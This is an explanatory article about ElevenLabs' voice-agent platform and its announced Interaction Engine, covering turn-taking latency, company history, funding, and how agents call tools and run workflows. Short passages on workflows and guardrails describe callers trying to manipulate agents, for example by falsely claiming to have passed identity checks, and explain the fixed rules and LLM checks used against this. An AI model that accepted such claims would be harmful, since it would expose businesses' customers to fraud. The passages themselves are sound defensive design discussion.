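# ElevenLabs' Interaction Engine and its plan to be the interaction layer for AI

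## What a voice agent is made of, and what ElevenLabs announced

ElevenLabs is an AI company that makes models for generating and transcribing speech. It also runs ElevenAgents, a platform on which businesses build agents, software that talks with their customers. On 11 November 2026, at a summit in New York, the company said it was building "the interaction layer for AI" and previewed a system called the Interaction Engine. The company's account of the day, Murphy's *Building the interaction layer for AI* (2026), describes the engine in two short paragraphs. The engine handles conversational timing, meaning when an agent starts and stops talking. It can also pick which large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles each part of an exchange. For example, a cheap LLM might find out what a caller wants, and a frontier model, one of the most capable and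 usually most expensive LLMs, would handle anything complicated.

### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can look things up or take actions during it. The common design is a chain of three models. A speech to text (STT) model turns the caller's audio into text, an LLM writes the reply, and a text to speech (TTS) model turns the reply into audio. ElevenLabs' help page *What is ElevenAgents?* compares the three to ears, a brain and a voice. That comparison leaves out timing, but the platform's documentation, *ElevenAgents*, lists a turn-taking model as a fourth core component.

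Suppose a customer calls a shop and asks, "Has my order shipped yet, or is it still processing?" Limebear's *Interaction models*, an undated ElevenLabs article, follows this question through the company's software.

The caller's phone or browser measures the amplitude of the sound thousands of times a second and streams the numbers to a server. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, a slice of 25 milliseconds (ms) holds 400 numbers, according to AI Engineer's guide *Voice AI*. The STT model typically converts such slices into patterns of frequencies, and the patterns into words. ElevenLabs' STT models are called Scribe, and the live version runs about 150 ms behind the speaker's voice, according to Limebear. Its first guesses are provisional. If "four" turns out to be "forty", the agent has to discard any work it began based on "four".

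While the transcript grows, the system also has to decide whether the caller has finished. This is part of turn-taking, which means working out when the other speaker is done, when to start speaking and when to stop. In Limebear's example, the words "or is it still processing?" mark the end of the caller's turn because the shop is now expected to reply.

The transcript then goes to the LLM, which processes text as tokens. A token is often a whole short word or part of a longer one. Suppliers usually charge by the token, so long instructions and long conversations cost more. The LLM produces its reply one token at a time, so the TTS model can start turning the opening words into speech while the LLM is still producing the rest.

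The caller's question is a small part of the LLM's input. ElevenLabs builds every request from the conversation so far, material retrieved from a knowledge base, and the available tools. Limebear adds the system prompt, which contains the business's standing instructions to the agent.

None of this necessarily includes the location of a particular customer's parcel. In the method Limebear describes, software retrieves the order record from the shop's systems and gives it to the LLM before the LLM writes anything. The other method is a tool call, in which the LLM first outputs a structured request to run a particular piece of software, such as an order lookup with the order number filled in. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the STT model finalises the transcript, the LLM runs once and names the tool,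 the tool runs, the LLM runs again and writes the reply, and the TTS model speaks it. An agent can also use tool calls to change things, such as cancelling the order.

A TTS model then turns the reply, perhaps "It shipped this morning", into sound. It has to use context to work out pronunciation, because "read" sounds different in "I read every day" and "I read yesterday". A conventional neural system predicts a pattern of frequencies for the sentence, and another component, called a vocoder, turns the pattern into a waveform. ElevenLabs offers a choice between speed and expression. Limebear gives a latency of under 75 ms for Flash v2.5, the fast model, and recommends Eleven v3 Conversational for livelier delivery. The caller starts hearing the answer before the model has finished generating the sentence.

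### The gap between turns

Latency is the delay between asking a system for something and getting it. The latency that matters to a caller is the time between the end of their last word and the first sound of the reply. People expect this delay to be very short.

The main cross-language evidence is *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), which compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to those with many millions of speakers. Speakers of all ten generally avoided talking over one another and kept the silence between turns short. Each language's average gap fell within 250 ms of the average across all ten. A later review, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), lists the averages, including 7 ms for Japanese, 108 ms for Dutch, 236 ms for English and 468 ms for Danish.

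These numbers come only from answers to yes–no questions in filmed conversations, and the researchers counted an early nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer. Other studies of English in the same review give averages between 410 and 480 ms. But people take turns faster on the telephone than face to face, and a newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of only 59 ms. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* cautions that in many of the quickest changes of speaker, the next speaker starts with "mm-hm" or a filler word. An agent reporting on a parcel has to give a longer answer. Still, studies repeatedly find a typical gap of around a fifth of a second.

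That number is surprising because people need at least 600 ms to produce even a single word when naming a picture. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners must predict where a turn is heading and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. In one experiment they describe, brain recordings showed signs of preparation about halfway through a turn when its ending was predictable. People therefore reply quickly largely because they listen and prepare at the same time. A voice agent that waits for silence before starting its LLM lacks that advantage, however fast its parts are.

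Silence is also not a reliable sign that someone has finished speaking. In one set of measurements from the review, pauses after which the same speaker carried on were on average about 140 ms longer than gaps between two different speakers. An agent that answers after a fixed length of silence will therefore cut people off if the wait is short and leave noticeable delays if it is long.

A voice agent that takes two seconds to deliver good news may sound as though the news is bad. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to go with unwelcome answers, and that in experiments listeners begin to infer reluctance at about 600 ms. In one of their examples, a caller asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself: "Probably not." Interrupting can be worse for business. In *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You* (2025), Tom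 Shapland, a product manager at the voice software company LiveKit, gives the example of a patient on the phone to a dentist's voice agent. The agent interrupts, the patient hangs up, and the dentist stops paying the developer.

Callers may tolerate longer delays from a machine than from a person. The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), a virtual-reality experiment in which participants talked with nine animated characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, markedly so beyond four seconds. A thinking gesture with a spoken "Hmm, let's see..." made the wait seem shorter, while a loading icon with a processing sound had no significant effect. These results suggest that replies can take much longer than 200 ms before the experience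 gets markedly worse. But the shortest delay tested was 1.5 seconds, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would notice or value faster replies. The animated characters could also fill a silence with facial expressions and gestures, which a voice agent on the phone can't do.

### Where the time goes

Designers of voice agents usually aim for a reply within about a second. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) breaks down that delay. Detecting the end of the turn and finishing the transcript takes 150 to 300 ms, the LLM needs about 500 ms to produce its first token, and the TTS model takes another 100 to 200 ms to produce its first audio. The total is 750 to 1,000 ms. A tool call run strictly in sequence adds another LLM run plus the tool's own running time, which easily pushes the reply past one second.

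A working chain can meet that target. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 755 ms to the first audio for a chain that used ElevenLabs for TTS. The ElevenLabs component took about 220 ms and varied least. The company quotes 75 ms for Flash, but suppliers' figures for generating speech often leave out network time. The LLM's delay varied most, from 278 to 784 ms through cloud services. In a chain like this one, the choice of LLM can change the total delay more than any speedup in TTS.

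That is a technical reason to handle timing and the choice of LLM in one system, as the Interaction Engine does. This is an inference, because in the announcement Murphy justifies the cheaper LLM by its effect on token use and does not mention speed.

Voice agents are slower when timed from the caller's side. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) timed three systems from outside: Pipecat and LiveKit, which are toolkits for building chains, and GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice system. Without a tool call, they took about 1.8, 2.1 and 2.1 seconds to reply, roughly ten times the typical human gap. GPT-Live's own timestamps did not cover around 1.5 seconds of its delay, so a supplier's latency figure can be accurate but include only a fraction of the caller's wait.

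In the same tests, GPT-Live's early speech masked some of the wait. In 65% of the replies that depended on a price or compensation lookup, it began speaking before the result arrived, typically about 650 ms before.

Some of the remaining delay comes from detecting that the caller has stopped. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) removed that delay by telling commercial voice services explicitly when a turn was over. OpenAI's GPT Realtime then answered in a median of 0.5 seconds, xAI's Grok Voice in 0.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 1.7. The study also had the services judge from silence whether a turn was over, using pauses after which the real speaker had carried on talking. The services held back entirely at no more than 2% of these pauses. Often they avoided talking into the pause only because they were slow to respond, so making such a system faster without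 changing anything else would make it interrupt more.

### What "layer" means

Engineers call part of a software system a layer when it does one kind of job and communicates with the parts next to it only through an agreed set of requests and replies. This lets one layer change without the others. A web browser, for example, works the same over wi-fi as over a cable because the networking software underneath gives it the same interface for both. ElevenLabs already sells a product built this way, called Speech Engine, which adds listening and speaking to an agent whose LLM runs on the customer's own server. According to ElevenLabs' documentation, it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or any other model that produces text, so the customer can replace the LLM without changing the speech part.

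The shop's phone line has three layers. The first is the LLMs. The second is the business systems, meaning the order database and the customer relationship management (CRM) system, where the shop keeps its record of each customer. The third, which ElevenLabs wants to provide, sits between the caller and the other two. It takes in speech, manages turn-taking, passes requests to the LLMs and the business systems, and speaks the result. Murphy introduces the phrase "interaction layer" by describing a goal, AI that feels natural and intuitive to use, but doesn't list the components, so readers have to infer the layer's boundaries from the company's products.

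One explicit limit on ElevenLabs' role is that the CRM remains the primary customer record, Murphy writes, even with a new feature that remembers returning callers. Ashley Kramer, ElevenLabs' chief revenue officer, described another limit in an interview three weeks after the summit, which Anthony reported in *AI agent orchestration gets a voice with IBM and ElevenLabs* (2026). Kramer said IBM provides an "orchestration layer", software that coordinates a company's many agents, with ElevenLabs "putting the interaction on top of it". IBM also supplies the knowledge of the business's policies and systems. In that arrangement, IBM's software sits between ElevenLabs and the customer records.

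The middle is attractive because powerful models are now widely available. When it announced Kramer's appointment, ElevenLabs (2026) said the next challenge was making AI useful and trusted in dealings with people. A company in the middle could let its customers switch LLMs whenever prices or abilities changed and still collect a fee for every conversation.

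## 2022 to early 2026: from speech synthesis to an agent platform

At first, ElevenLabs supplied only synthetic speech. Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, friends since high school in Warsaw, founded the company in April 2022. Staniszewski had worked at the data company Palantir and Dabkowski at Google. They wanted to fix film dubbing. In Poland, a single narrator often reads every part in a foreign film, male and female, in a monotone. In *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski*, a 2025 interview by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, Staniszewski says the idea came in late 2021, when Dabkowski was about to watch a film dubbed that way with his girlfriend, who didn't speak English. The founders imagined software that would translate a film and keep the actors' own voices, but first they needed a machine voice that sounded human.

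### A voice that could read a book

According to Staniszewski, few researchers were working on speech at the time, and nobody had effectively applied to audio the methods behind recent progress in text and images. Speech models are also smaller than LLMs, so a start-up with less computing power could compete with much richer companies.

The company's text-to-speech model took two inputs, the text and a representation of a voice. It had to use the whole passage, because later words can change how earlier ones should sound. Staniszewski's example is "What a wonderful day", which should sound cheerful unless the next words are "I said sarcastically". The developers let the model learn which voice characteristics mattered instead of using fixed categories such as age or sex.

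Training data was a bigger problem for speech than for text. Good recordings were scarce, and few had accurate transcripts or notes on the speaker's emotion. ElevenLabs built its own transcription software and had people label recordings by hand, so it was working on speech-to-text long before it sold a speech-to-text product.

ElevenLabs opened a public test version of its speech synthesis software on 23 January 2023 (ElevenLabs, 2023). It could narrate long texts and clone a voice from a sample as short as five seconds without further training. Developers could also use these features from their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

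During a private test in late 2022, the product was little more than a text box with room for about a tweet. One author pasted in an entire book and got the recording onto an audiobook platform, at a time when most such platforms banned AI narration. The recording got good reviews, and the author came back with other writers who wanted the same thing. People who made YouTube videos with nobody on screen were also early users. By June 2023 the service had more than a million registered users, according to a company release in AIwire's *ElevenLabs Launches New Generative Voice AI Products, Announces $19M Series A Round* (2023). Some used it to voice characters in video games, and others to read web pages to visually impaired people.

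These customers no longer had to organise a recording. A newspaper could publish spoken articles without paying an actor or asking its reporters to read them, and a game studio could give a minor character a voice. ElevenLabs added dubbing, its original goal, around the end of 2023 and supported 32 languages for it by January 2025.

### Why the voice alone wasn't enough

Sam Sklar, ElevenLabs' head of growth, said in TechCrunch's *ElevenLabs now offers ability to build conversational AI agents* (2024) that many clients had already built conversational agents around the company's text-to-speech. He said the hardest parts were connecting a knowledge base and handling interruptions.

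Better voice quality solves neither problem. When a caller interrupts, software has to detect the incoming speech, stop the outgoing audio and cancel the rest of the LLM's reply. A company that supplies only TTS takes in text and returns audio, without access to the caller's speech.

The pattern was similar for delay. In spring 2024, a developer posted timings for a home-made agent in the Hacker News discussion *Implementing Natural Conversational Agents with Elixir*. Google's speech-to-text took about 200 ms to finish the transcript after the speaker stopped, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took 350 to 400 ms to produce its first token. ElevenLabs' faster text-to-speech model took 600 to 800 ms, at least as long as the other two steps combined. The developer hid the wait by playing filler audio immediately, but then had to make the LLM's response continue naturally from the filler.

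ElevenLabs sped up its own part of the chain, speech synthesis. Limebear, in *What is conversational AI latency and what impacts it?*, says older TTS models took two to three seconds to start speaking, and that Flash v2.5 cut this to a fraction of a second. But even if speech synthesis had taken no time, the developer's chain would still have had a delay of 550 to 600 ms. Detecting that the caller had finished speaking could add to that, as could network trips between models hosted by different companies. Limebear recommends hosting the models close together, which a TTS supplier can't arrange on its own.

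Limebear's article is consistent with Sklar's explanation at the launch, but it is weaker evidence of the company's motives in 2024 because it is later marketing for the agent platform. Moving into agents gave ElevenLabs control of transcription, turn-taking and speech, and of how they fitted together, but the LLM still usually came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Conversational AI, November 2024

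ElevenLabs launched Conversational AI, its first product for building agents, on 18 November 2024. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Conversational AI* describes speech-to-text, a large language model and text-to-speech joined by the company's own turn-taking software, which used a model to predict when a speaker had finished. The product also connected to Twilio, a service that links software to the phone network.

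Customers therefore no longer had to write the code that passed audio and text between the models, or decide when the agent should talk. They still had to supply the knowledge base, write the system prompt and connect their own software through tool calls.

When setting up an agent, the customer also chose its LLM, either a Gemini, GPT or Claude model or another one they connected themselves. ElevenLabs thought this choice would give it an edge over OpenAI's voice product, TechCrunch reported. The Interaction Engine, previewed two years later, would let software choose the model during the conversation. The 2024 product chained separate steps together, whereas ChatGPT's Advanced Voice processed speech directly, as Tom's Guide's *ElevenLabs drops new conversational AI* explained. Business plans paid $0.10 a minute and large users paid less, according to McKay's *ElevenLabs Launches New platform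 to Simplify Building Conversational AI Agents*.

Developers created more than 250,000 agents with it in the first two months. At a London hackathon in February 2025, two developers built a pair of agents that negotiated a hotel booking for a wedding. When the agents detected that they were both machines, they switched from English to modem-like tones. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* (2025) explains that the switch relied on a tool call, which ended the normal ElevenLabs call and started separate software for sending data as sound.

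A later update, Conversational AI 2.0, used pauses and sounds such as "um" to determine when an agent should stay silent, according to The Decoder, so that the agent would wait while a caller looked something up. The update also detected the caller's language automatically, where earlier versions had needed a manual switch.

By then, the slowest part of setting up an agent was often outside the speech chain. Staniszewski said in the 2025 interview that integrations with phone systems, CRM software and existing call-centre products probably took the most time. Some companies' internal information was also badly organised. A platform can reuse an integration built for one customer with the next, which gives it an advantage that a better voice model alone does not.

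The company then renamed the product ElevenLabs Agents. In its post on the change, ElevenLabs said the agents could now "talk, type and take action", and promised tools for designing workflows and testing agents in simulated conversations. It reported more than 2 million agents created since launch and more than 33 million conversations since the start of the year. That is an average of about 16 conversations per agent, which means many of the agents must have been experiments or very small projects.

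### Scribe and the three product families

The 2024 agent product included STT, but ElevenLabs did not yet sell it separately. ElevenLabs released Scribe, its first standalone STT model, in late February 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *ElevenLabs' new speech-to-text model claims 97% accuracy*). Scribe handled 99 languages, and its transcripts labelled the speakers and timestamped each word. It was not yet fast enough for live agents, but Von Känel, in *Meet Scribe*, promised that a low-latency version for real-time use would follow.

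By February 2026 ElevenLabs had too many products for one name, so it grouped them into three families. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents, ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI* presents the change as a move away from the "single-product perception" of the company. The families differ mainly in how much work the customer has to do.

ElevenAPI is for developers who want speech models inside their own products. They don't have to train or run the models, but they build everything around them. Users include Meta and Epic Games.

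ElevenAgents, the renamed agent platform, supplies much of the software around the models, including testing and monitoring tools. By February 2026 it had more than 400 ready-made connectors to business software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs more than triples valuation in $500M round* (2026). A drag-and-drop editor let businesses set rules, such as when a support agent should pass a customer to a person, without writing code. Deutsche Telekom, Revolut and the Ukrainian government were using the platform.

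ElevenCreative continues the original business. It lets publishers and marketers generate, edit and translate audio in more than 70 languages, add music, and make images and video with other companies' models. Customers don't need separate tools for recording, editing and translation.

### Revenue and funding

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions and continuing contracts at a given moment. Staniszewski described the growth of ElevenLabs' ARR at a conference in Paris, covered by Dina (2026) in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*. After the first human-sounding TTS model in early 2023, the company took about 20 months to reach $100 million, about ten more to reach $200 million, and another five to reach $300 million by the end of 2025. Gülen (2026) reports a year-end figure above $330 million in *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in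 annual revenue*.

If the count starts in January 2023, ElevenLabs reached its first $100 million around September or October 2024, before Conversational AI existed. It had built a large business on its voice models alone, helped by customers who were making their own agents. Revenue kept growing quickly after the agent platform launched, but Staniszewski's totals don't separate agents from narration or other products, so they don't show how much of the later growth came from agents.

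The shrinking intervals also make the acceleration look greater than it was. Growing from $100 million to $200 million in ten months requires growth of about 7% a month. At that rate, the next $100 million would have taken about six months, and it took five.

Investors put in $781 million over five rounds:

| Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $2 million | not announced |
| June 2023 | $19 million | not announced |
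| January 2024 | $80 million | $1.1 billion (reported) |
| January 2025 | $180 million | $3.3 billion |
| February 2026 | $500 million | $11 billion |

The January 2024 valuation comes from an unnamed source in Confino's *Another AI unicorn?* (2024). The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and ICONIQ Growth co-led the 2025 round, and Sequoia Capital led the 2026 round. Between those rounds, in September 2025, ElevenLabs let employees sell $100 million of their shares at a $6.6 billion valuation, as Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation* (2025) reported.

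ARR had just passed $200 million at the time of the share sale, so investors were valuing the company at roughly 33 times ARR. The February 2026 valuation was almost the same multiple, which gives little sign that investors were paying extra for the plan to move beyond voice. The company did say it would use the new money to expand ElevenAgents in particular.

### From "research company" to "interaction layer"

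In January 2023 ElevenLabs called itself "a research company developing AI voice synthesis software for creators and publishers", with no mention of call centres.

Two years later, with Conversational AI on sale, ElevenLabs (2025) still said that it "has always been, and will continue to be, an AI research company". Its stated ambition had widened from voice to building the world's most comprehensive platform for AI audio. By September 2025, it was calling itself "a leading AI audio research and deployment company" in an announcement about hiring in Britain and the United States (ElevenLabs, 2025). Adding "deployment" was fair, since its engineers now worked directly with large customers to set up agents.

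The February 2026 funding announcement, ElevenLabs (2026), went beyond audio. ElevenLabs raised the money "to transform the way we interact with technology", and Staniszewski wanted agents that could type and take action as well as talk. The phrase "interaction layer for AI" followed in November, in Murphy's account of the New York summit. Unlike the earlier phrases, which describe what ElevenLabs makes, it describes a position between people and other companies' AI models.

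ElevenLabs has kept its older speech synthesis business. Publishers Weekly reported in 2026 that the company was reorganising its audiobook services, which its head of publisher partnerships called "doubling-down on audiobooks". After the summit, the company's home page was still titled *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*.

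## How ElevenAgents ran a conversation in the first half of 2026

Months before the summit, ElevenAgents had software that decided when an agent should talk. It also had an orchestration engine, which assembled each LLM request and coordinated the models and tools. The orchestration engine is not the Interaction Engine, despite the similar name. ElevenLabs has documented the older software in far more detail than the Interaction Engine, which presumably builds on it.

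### Has the caller finished?

*Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026) breaks turn-taking into three questions. Is there speech right now? If the agent is silent, has the caller finished speaking? If the agent is talking, is the caller interrupting?

Voice activity detection (VAD) answers the first question by classifying each short slice of audio as speech or non-speech. The simplest agents also use it to answer the second, replying once they have detected no speech for a fixed time. A silence threshold of 700 ms adds 700 ms to every turn, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice agent latency optimization*, and this is often the largest delay a developer can control.

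A shorter threshold makes the agent cut people off. LiveKit's eot-bench test measures this trade-off on recordings of real users, treating every pause within a turn as a chance to answer too early. With a delay budget of 300 ms, a detector relying on silence alone had a false cut-off rate of 55.6%, according to *TurnWave*, the page for another detector scored on the same test. The rate fell to 21.7% at 600 ms and 5% at 1.6 seconds.

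A caller's words can help show whether they have finished speaking. If an agent has asked for a US phone number and the caller stops after six digits, four are still missing. Intonation helps little here, because people tend to read out digits in a flat tone. LiveKit's *Improved end-of-turn model cuts Voice AI interruptions 39%* describes a small language model trained to handle such cases. The model wrongly ended turns at 11.3% of the test points where the speaker hadn't finished, averaged over 14 languages, compared with 18.7% for the previous version. Both versions were set to catch 99.3% of real endings.

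Words alone aren't enough to tell whether a caller has finished, though. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* gives the example of a customer who says "I would like to order one large pizza" and pauses. The customer may be done or may be about to add garlic bread. The transcript is the same in both cases, but the pitch and rhythm of the voice often differ. Likewise, "Has my order shipped yet" is already a complete question, so an agent that reads only the words could reply before the shop's caller adds "or is it still processing?"

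LiveKit's newer detector, released in June 2026, works directly from the audio and uses both the words and how they are spoken. On LiveKit's eot-bench test, the detector's false cut-off rate at 300 ms was 9.9%, against 12.9% for Deepgram's Flux and 27.7% for ultraVAD. At 600 ms it was 4.5%, against 5.5% for Soniox and 9.9% for Flux. LiveKit is a rival of ElevenLabs and designed the test itself, but it released the code and data so that others can rerun it. The write-up gives no result for ElevenLabs, so these figures don't show whether ElevenLabs' turn-taking is better or worse.

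Limebear says ElevenLabs' detector uses the flow of the conversation instead of waiting for a fixed silence, but gives no error rate. By mid-2026 customers could choose between two versions of the detection model, and the newer one, turn_v3, was the default. They could also set how quickly the agent reacted. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* lists three levels of "turn eagerness" (eager, normal and patient) and recommends patient for collecting phone numbers and addresses. Another setting makes the agent wait longer while a caller spells something out.

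LiveKit argues that turn detection belongs in the software that connects the models, because if it sits inside one supplier's STT model, changing supplier also changes how the agent handles pauses. LiveKit has an interest in this argument, since it supplies that kind of software. ElevenLabs supplies both the connecting software and STT models, and in November 2026 it added turn prediction to an STT model, Scribe v3 Live.

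### Starting the reply early

An agent can save time by preparing a reply early, as people do, while remaining cautious about when it speaks. In February 2026 ElevenLabs added a setting for this called speculative turn. During a silence, the software sends the conversation to the LLM before it has determined that the caller has finished. If the caller has finished, the LLM has already started generating the reply. If the caller carries on, the software discards that reply and tries again with the longer transcript.

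Suppose the shop's caller pauses after "yet". The first request asks the LLM to answer "Has my order shipped yet". The caller then adds "or is it still processing?", so the first request is out of date and a second one follows. The LLM's supplier may charge for both, and ElevenLabs warns in its developer notes that the setting may increase LLM costs. ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* adds that a single turn can produce several requests with the same context.

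ElevenLabs doesn't say how much time the early start saves or how much it costs. Telnyx, a communications company, says that for agents using Deepgram's Flux, it typically saves 150 to 250 ms and requires 50 to 70% more LLM calls. Telnyx's *Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT* (2026) reports a median saving of about 150 ms when the early start triggers, and about 350 ms in the top 5% of cases. Telnyx holds back the audio until Flux confirms that the turn is over, so a wrong guess costs money but doesn't interrupt the caller.

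ElevenLabs' own numbers may differ, but the same trade-off applies. Each discarded request costs more with a more expensive LLM, so a business might reasonably start a cheap model early but wait for more certainty before starting a frontier model. This is another reason to handle timing and the choice of LLM together, although ElevenLabs hasn't said that the Interaction Engine works this way.

### Interruptions, "mm-hmm" and silence

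VAD is also unreliable for detecting interruptions. LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* explains that sighs, coughs and a listener's "mm-hmm" can all trigger it. An agent that stops for each of these keeps breaking off mid-sentence. ElevenAgents lets customers list words, such as "okay" and "mm-hmm", that the agent should talk through, but a word list can't distinguish an "okay" meant as encouragement from one meant as an attempt to take over.

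Customers can turn off interruptions altogether, which ElevenLabs recommends for legal disclaimers and safety instructions. The agent can also mistake background voices for the caller. The November 2026 version of ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* describes a newer feature for enterprise customers that detects a second voice and asks the caller to move somewhere quieter.

If the LLM hasn't replied within a set time, the soft timeout feature makes the agent say a filler phrase to break the silence. The standard phrase is "Hhmmmm...yeah.", but a small LLM can instead write one based on the last few messages. ElevenLabs advises against fillers such as "One second..." because nobody knows how long the wait will be.

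The soft timeout is off by default, and the recommended setting is three seconds. That is too long to cover an ordinary delay of one or two seconds, which can already sound like reluctance. Customers can set it as low as half a second, but the agent might then hum before a large share of its replies.

If the caller goes quiet, the agent prompts them after a set time of 1 to 30 seconds. ElevenLabs also offers a tool that lets the agent skip its turn when the caller says something like "just a sec". If VAD has detected no speech by the end of the wait, an optional setting makes the software transcribe the stored audio again, in case it missed a quiet answer.

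### What the orchestration engine sends to the LLM

Each LLM request includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, and the name, description and list of inputs of every tool the agent may use, whether or not the caller needs it. Adding tools therefore uses more tokens and makes it harder for the LLM to choose between them.

ElevenLabs recommends using a tool's description to explain what the tool does, and the system prompt to explain when to use it. In its example, a tool called lookup_order takes an order number and returns the order's status, contents, shipping address and tracking number. The instruction to use it after verifying the customer's identity goes in the system prompt, so another agent can use the tool under different rules.

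Once the lookup finishes, the engine adds the result to the conversation. It can also save values, such as the order's status, as variables for later prompts and tool calls. ElevenLabs uses several models for knowledge base searches so that they still work when the caller's latest words are a follow-up or an acknowledgement with no explicit question.

After the call, an LLM checks the transcript and the record of tool use against the business's criteria for success. A call that fails any one criterion counts as a failure. The LLM also extracts details for other systems, such as a sales lead for the CRM.

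### When a tool runs

By default, a tool runs as soon as the LLM requests it. ElevenLabs calls this immediate mode, and it suits quick lookups. The agent can say "Let me check that for you" while the lookup runs, and the platform extends this filler for slower tools to match the expected wait.

A payment needs different timing. In what ElevenLabs calls post-tool speech mode, the tool runs after the agent has finished speaking, although the name suggests the reverse. An agent might say "I'm going to charge your saved card $40 now", and the caller has until the end of the sentence to object. In immediate mode, the payment could go through before the caller had heard about it, and interrupting the agent would not reverse it. Post-tool speech mode also suits transferring a call or hanging up, because the caller is told before it happens.

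Waiting still protects the caller less than asking permission. A caller who says nothing, or objects too late, pays anyway. If the business has turned off interruptions for that message, the caller may not be able to stop the payment by speaking. A business that wants explicit consent should have the agent ask for it and check the answer before requesting the payment.

The third mode, async, runs the tool in the background while the conversation continues. It suits jobs such as sending a confirmation email, where the agent doesn't need the result for its reply. But the agent then can't assure the caller that the email went out.

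### Workflows

An LLM may not follow an instruction in its system prompt, so a shop that must verify a customer's identity before discussing an order can use Workflows, a visual editor that lays out a conversation as a graph. The main nodes are sub-agents with narrow jobs, and the lines between them show the permitted moves.

In the shop, one sub-agent might verify the caller, another answer questions about orders, and a third handle refunds. All three share any common tools and documents, as well as the base system prompt, which sets the tone and general rules. Only the refund sub-agent has the refund policy and the refund tool. When the conversation moves to another sub-agent, its history carries over, so the caller doesn't have to repeat anything. The engine rebuilds the rest of the agent's set-up for the new job.

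Some moves follow fixed rules, such as "go to orders if the identity check succeeded". Others depend on an LLM's judgement, such as whether the caller wants a refund. The engine requests that judgement separately from the agent's reply, so the rules for moving don't affect what the agent says. ElevenLabs recommends fixed rules where correctness is critical. An LLM might accept a caller's claim to have passed the identity check, but a rule tied to the check's result isn't affected by what the caller says.

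This separation can create what ElevenLabs calls "knowledge silos". For example, the refund sub-agent may not have the right document to answer a caller's question about delivery times. ElevenLabs therefore recommends a single agent when a strict order of steps isn't important.

Timing settings can also vary within a workflow, so an agent can wait longer before responding while it collects a phone number and respond sooner elsewhere. The customer sets up all these routes in advance.

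### Guardrails and Zero Retention Mode

In its article on the orchestration engine, ElevenLabs describes guardrails as checks that run outside the agent's prompt and that neither the model nor the caller can bypass. *Guardrails*, the company's documentation for a redesigned version that was still in alpha testing in June 2026, qualifies this description.

The redesigned system strengthens the instructions in the system prompt, checks the caller's words for attempts to manipulate the agent, and checks the agent's replies. A business can write its own rules for replies in ordinary language, for example that a bank's agent must not recommend investments. A small LLM then checks every reply against each rule, which adds to the bill, and it can make mistakes as any LLM can.

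Checking whether a reply breaks a rule also takes time. In blocking mode, the agent waits for the check to finish before it speaks, which typically adds 200 to 500 ms. If the reply fails, the LLM can try again up to three times. In streaming mode, which ElevenLabs recommends for voice agents, the agent starts speaking straight away. If the reply fails, the agent can only end the call, and the caller may hear up to about half a second of the reply first.

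These rules apply to what the agent is about to say, so they are probably poorly suited to enforcing hard limits on actions such as refunds. A check in the refund software or a fixed rule in a workflow would be safer.

Some callers share medical or other sensitive information. ElevenLabs offers enterprise clients a Zero Retention Mode, in which the platform processes the call in memory and stores nothing afterwards. The customer can't review transcripts or recordings in the ElevenLabs dashboard, which makes a bad call harder to investigate. The platform can still send the transcript and analysis to the customer's own systems, and the customer is responsible for what those systems keep.

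According to the article on the orchestration engine, the mode also limited the choice of LLMs by default to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, because those suppliers had agreed by contract not to keep the data or train on it. To use another LLM, the customer had to sign its own agreement with the supplier and get approval from ElevenLabs' safety team.

### How long the shop's caller waits

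ElevenLabs' headline figures suggest that a one-second reply leaves about 675 ms for the LLM, the network and everything else. Scribe v2 Realtime, the live speech-to-text model, takes 150 ms, the orchestration engine takes less than 100 ms, and Flash v2.5 takes 75 ms, for a total of at most 325 ms.

But these figures measure different things. Scribe's 150 ms is the lag of its provisional transcript, so most of the words are ready before the caller stops talking. Flash's 75 ms is the time the model spends generating audio. The caller also waits for the network and for their device to start playing the sound. ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency* puts a network round trip at 20 to 200 ms and notes that audio players commonly buffer 500 ms of sound before they start. A buffer that size would add more delay than the three headline figures combined.

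The inference figure varies between ElevenLabs' pages. *Meet Flash* gives 75 ms "+ application & network latency", while another page gives 50 ms after hardware upgrades. *Latency optimization*, as of December 2026, gives a median of about 100 ms, also excluding network latency. With network latency included, the same page gives 100 to 150 ms in North America and Europe and 150 to 200 ms in South Asia.

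The company's guide to reducing latency gives a more useful budget, covering the whole wait from the caller's last word to the first sound of the reply. The numbers are illustrative, for an English-language agent on servers fairly close to the user. The second column is the 95th percentile, the delay that one turn in twenty exceeds.

| Stage | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing audio and detecting the end of the turn | 120 ms | 280 ms |
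| Finishing the transcript | 60 ms | 150 ms |
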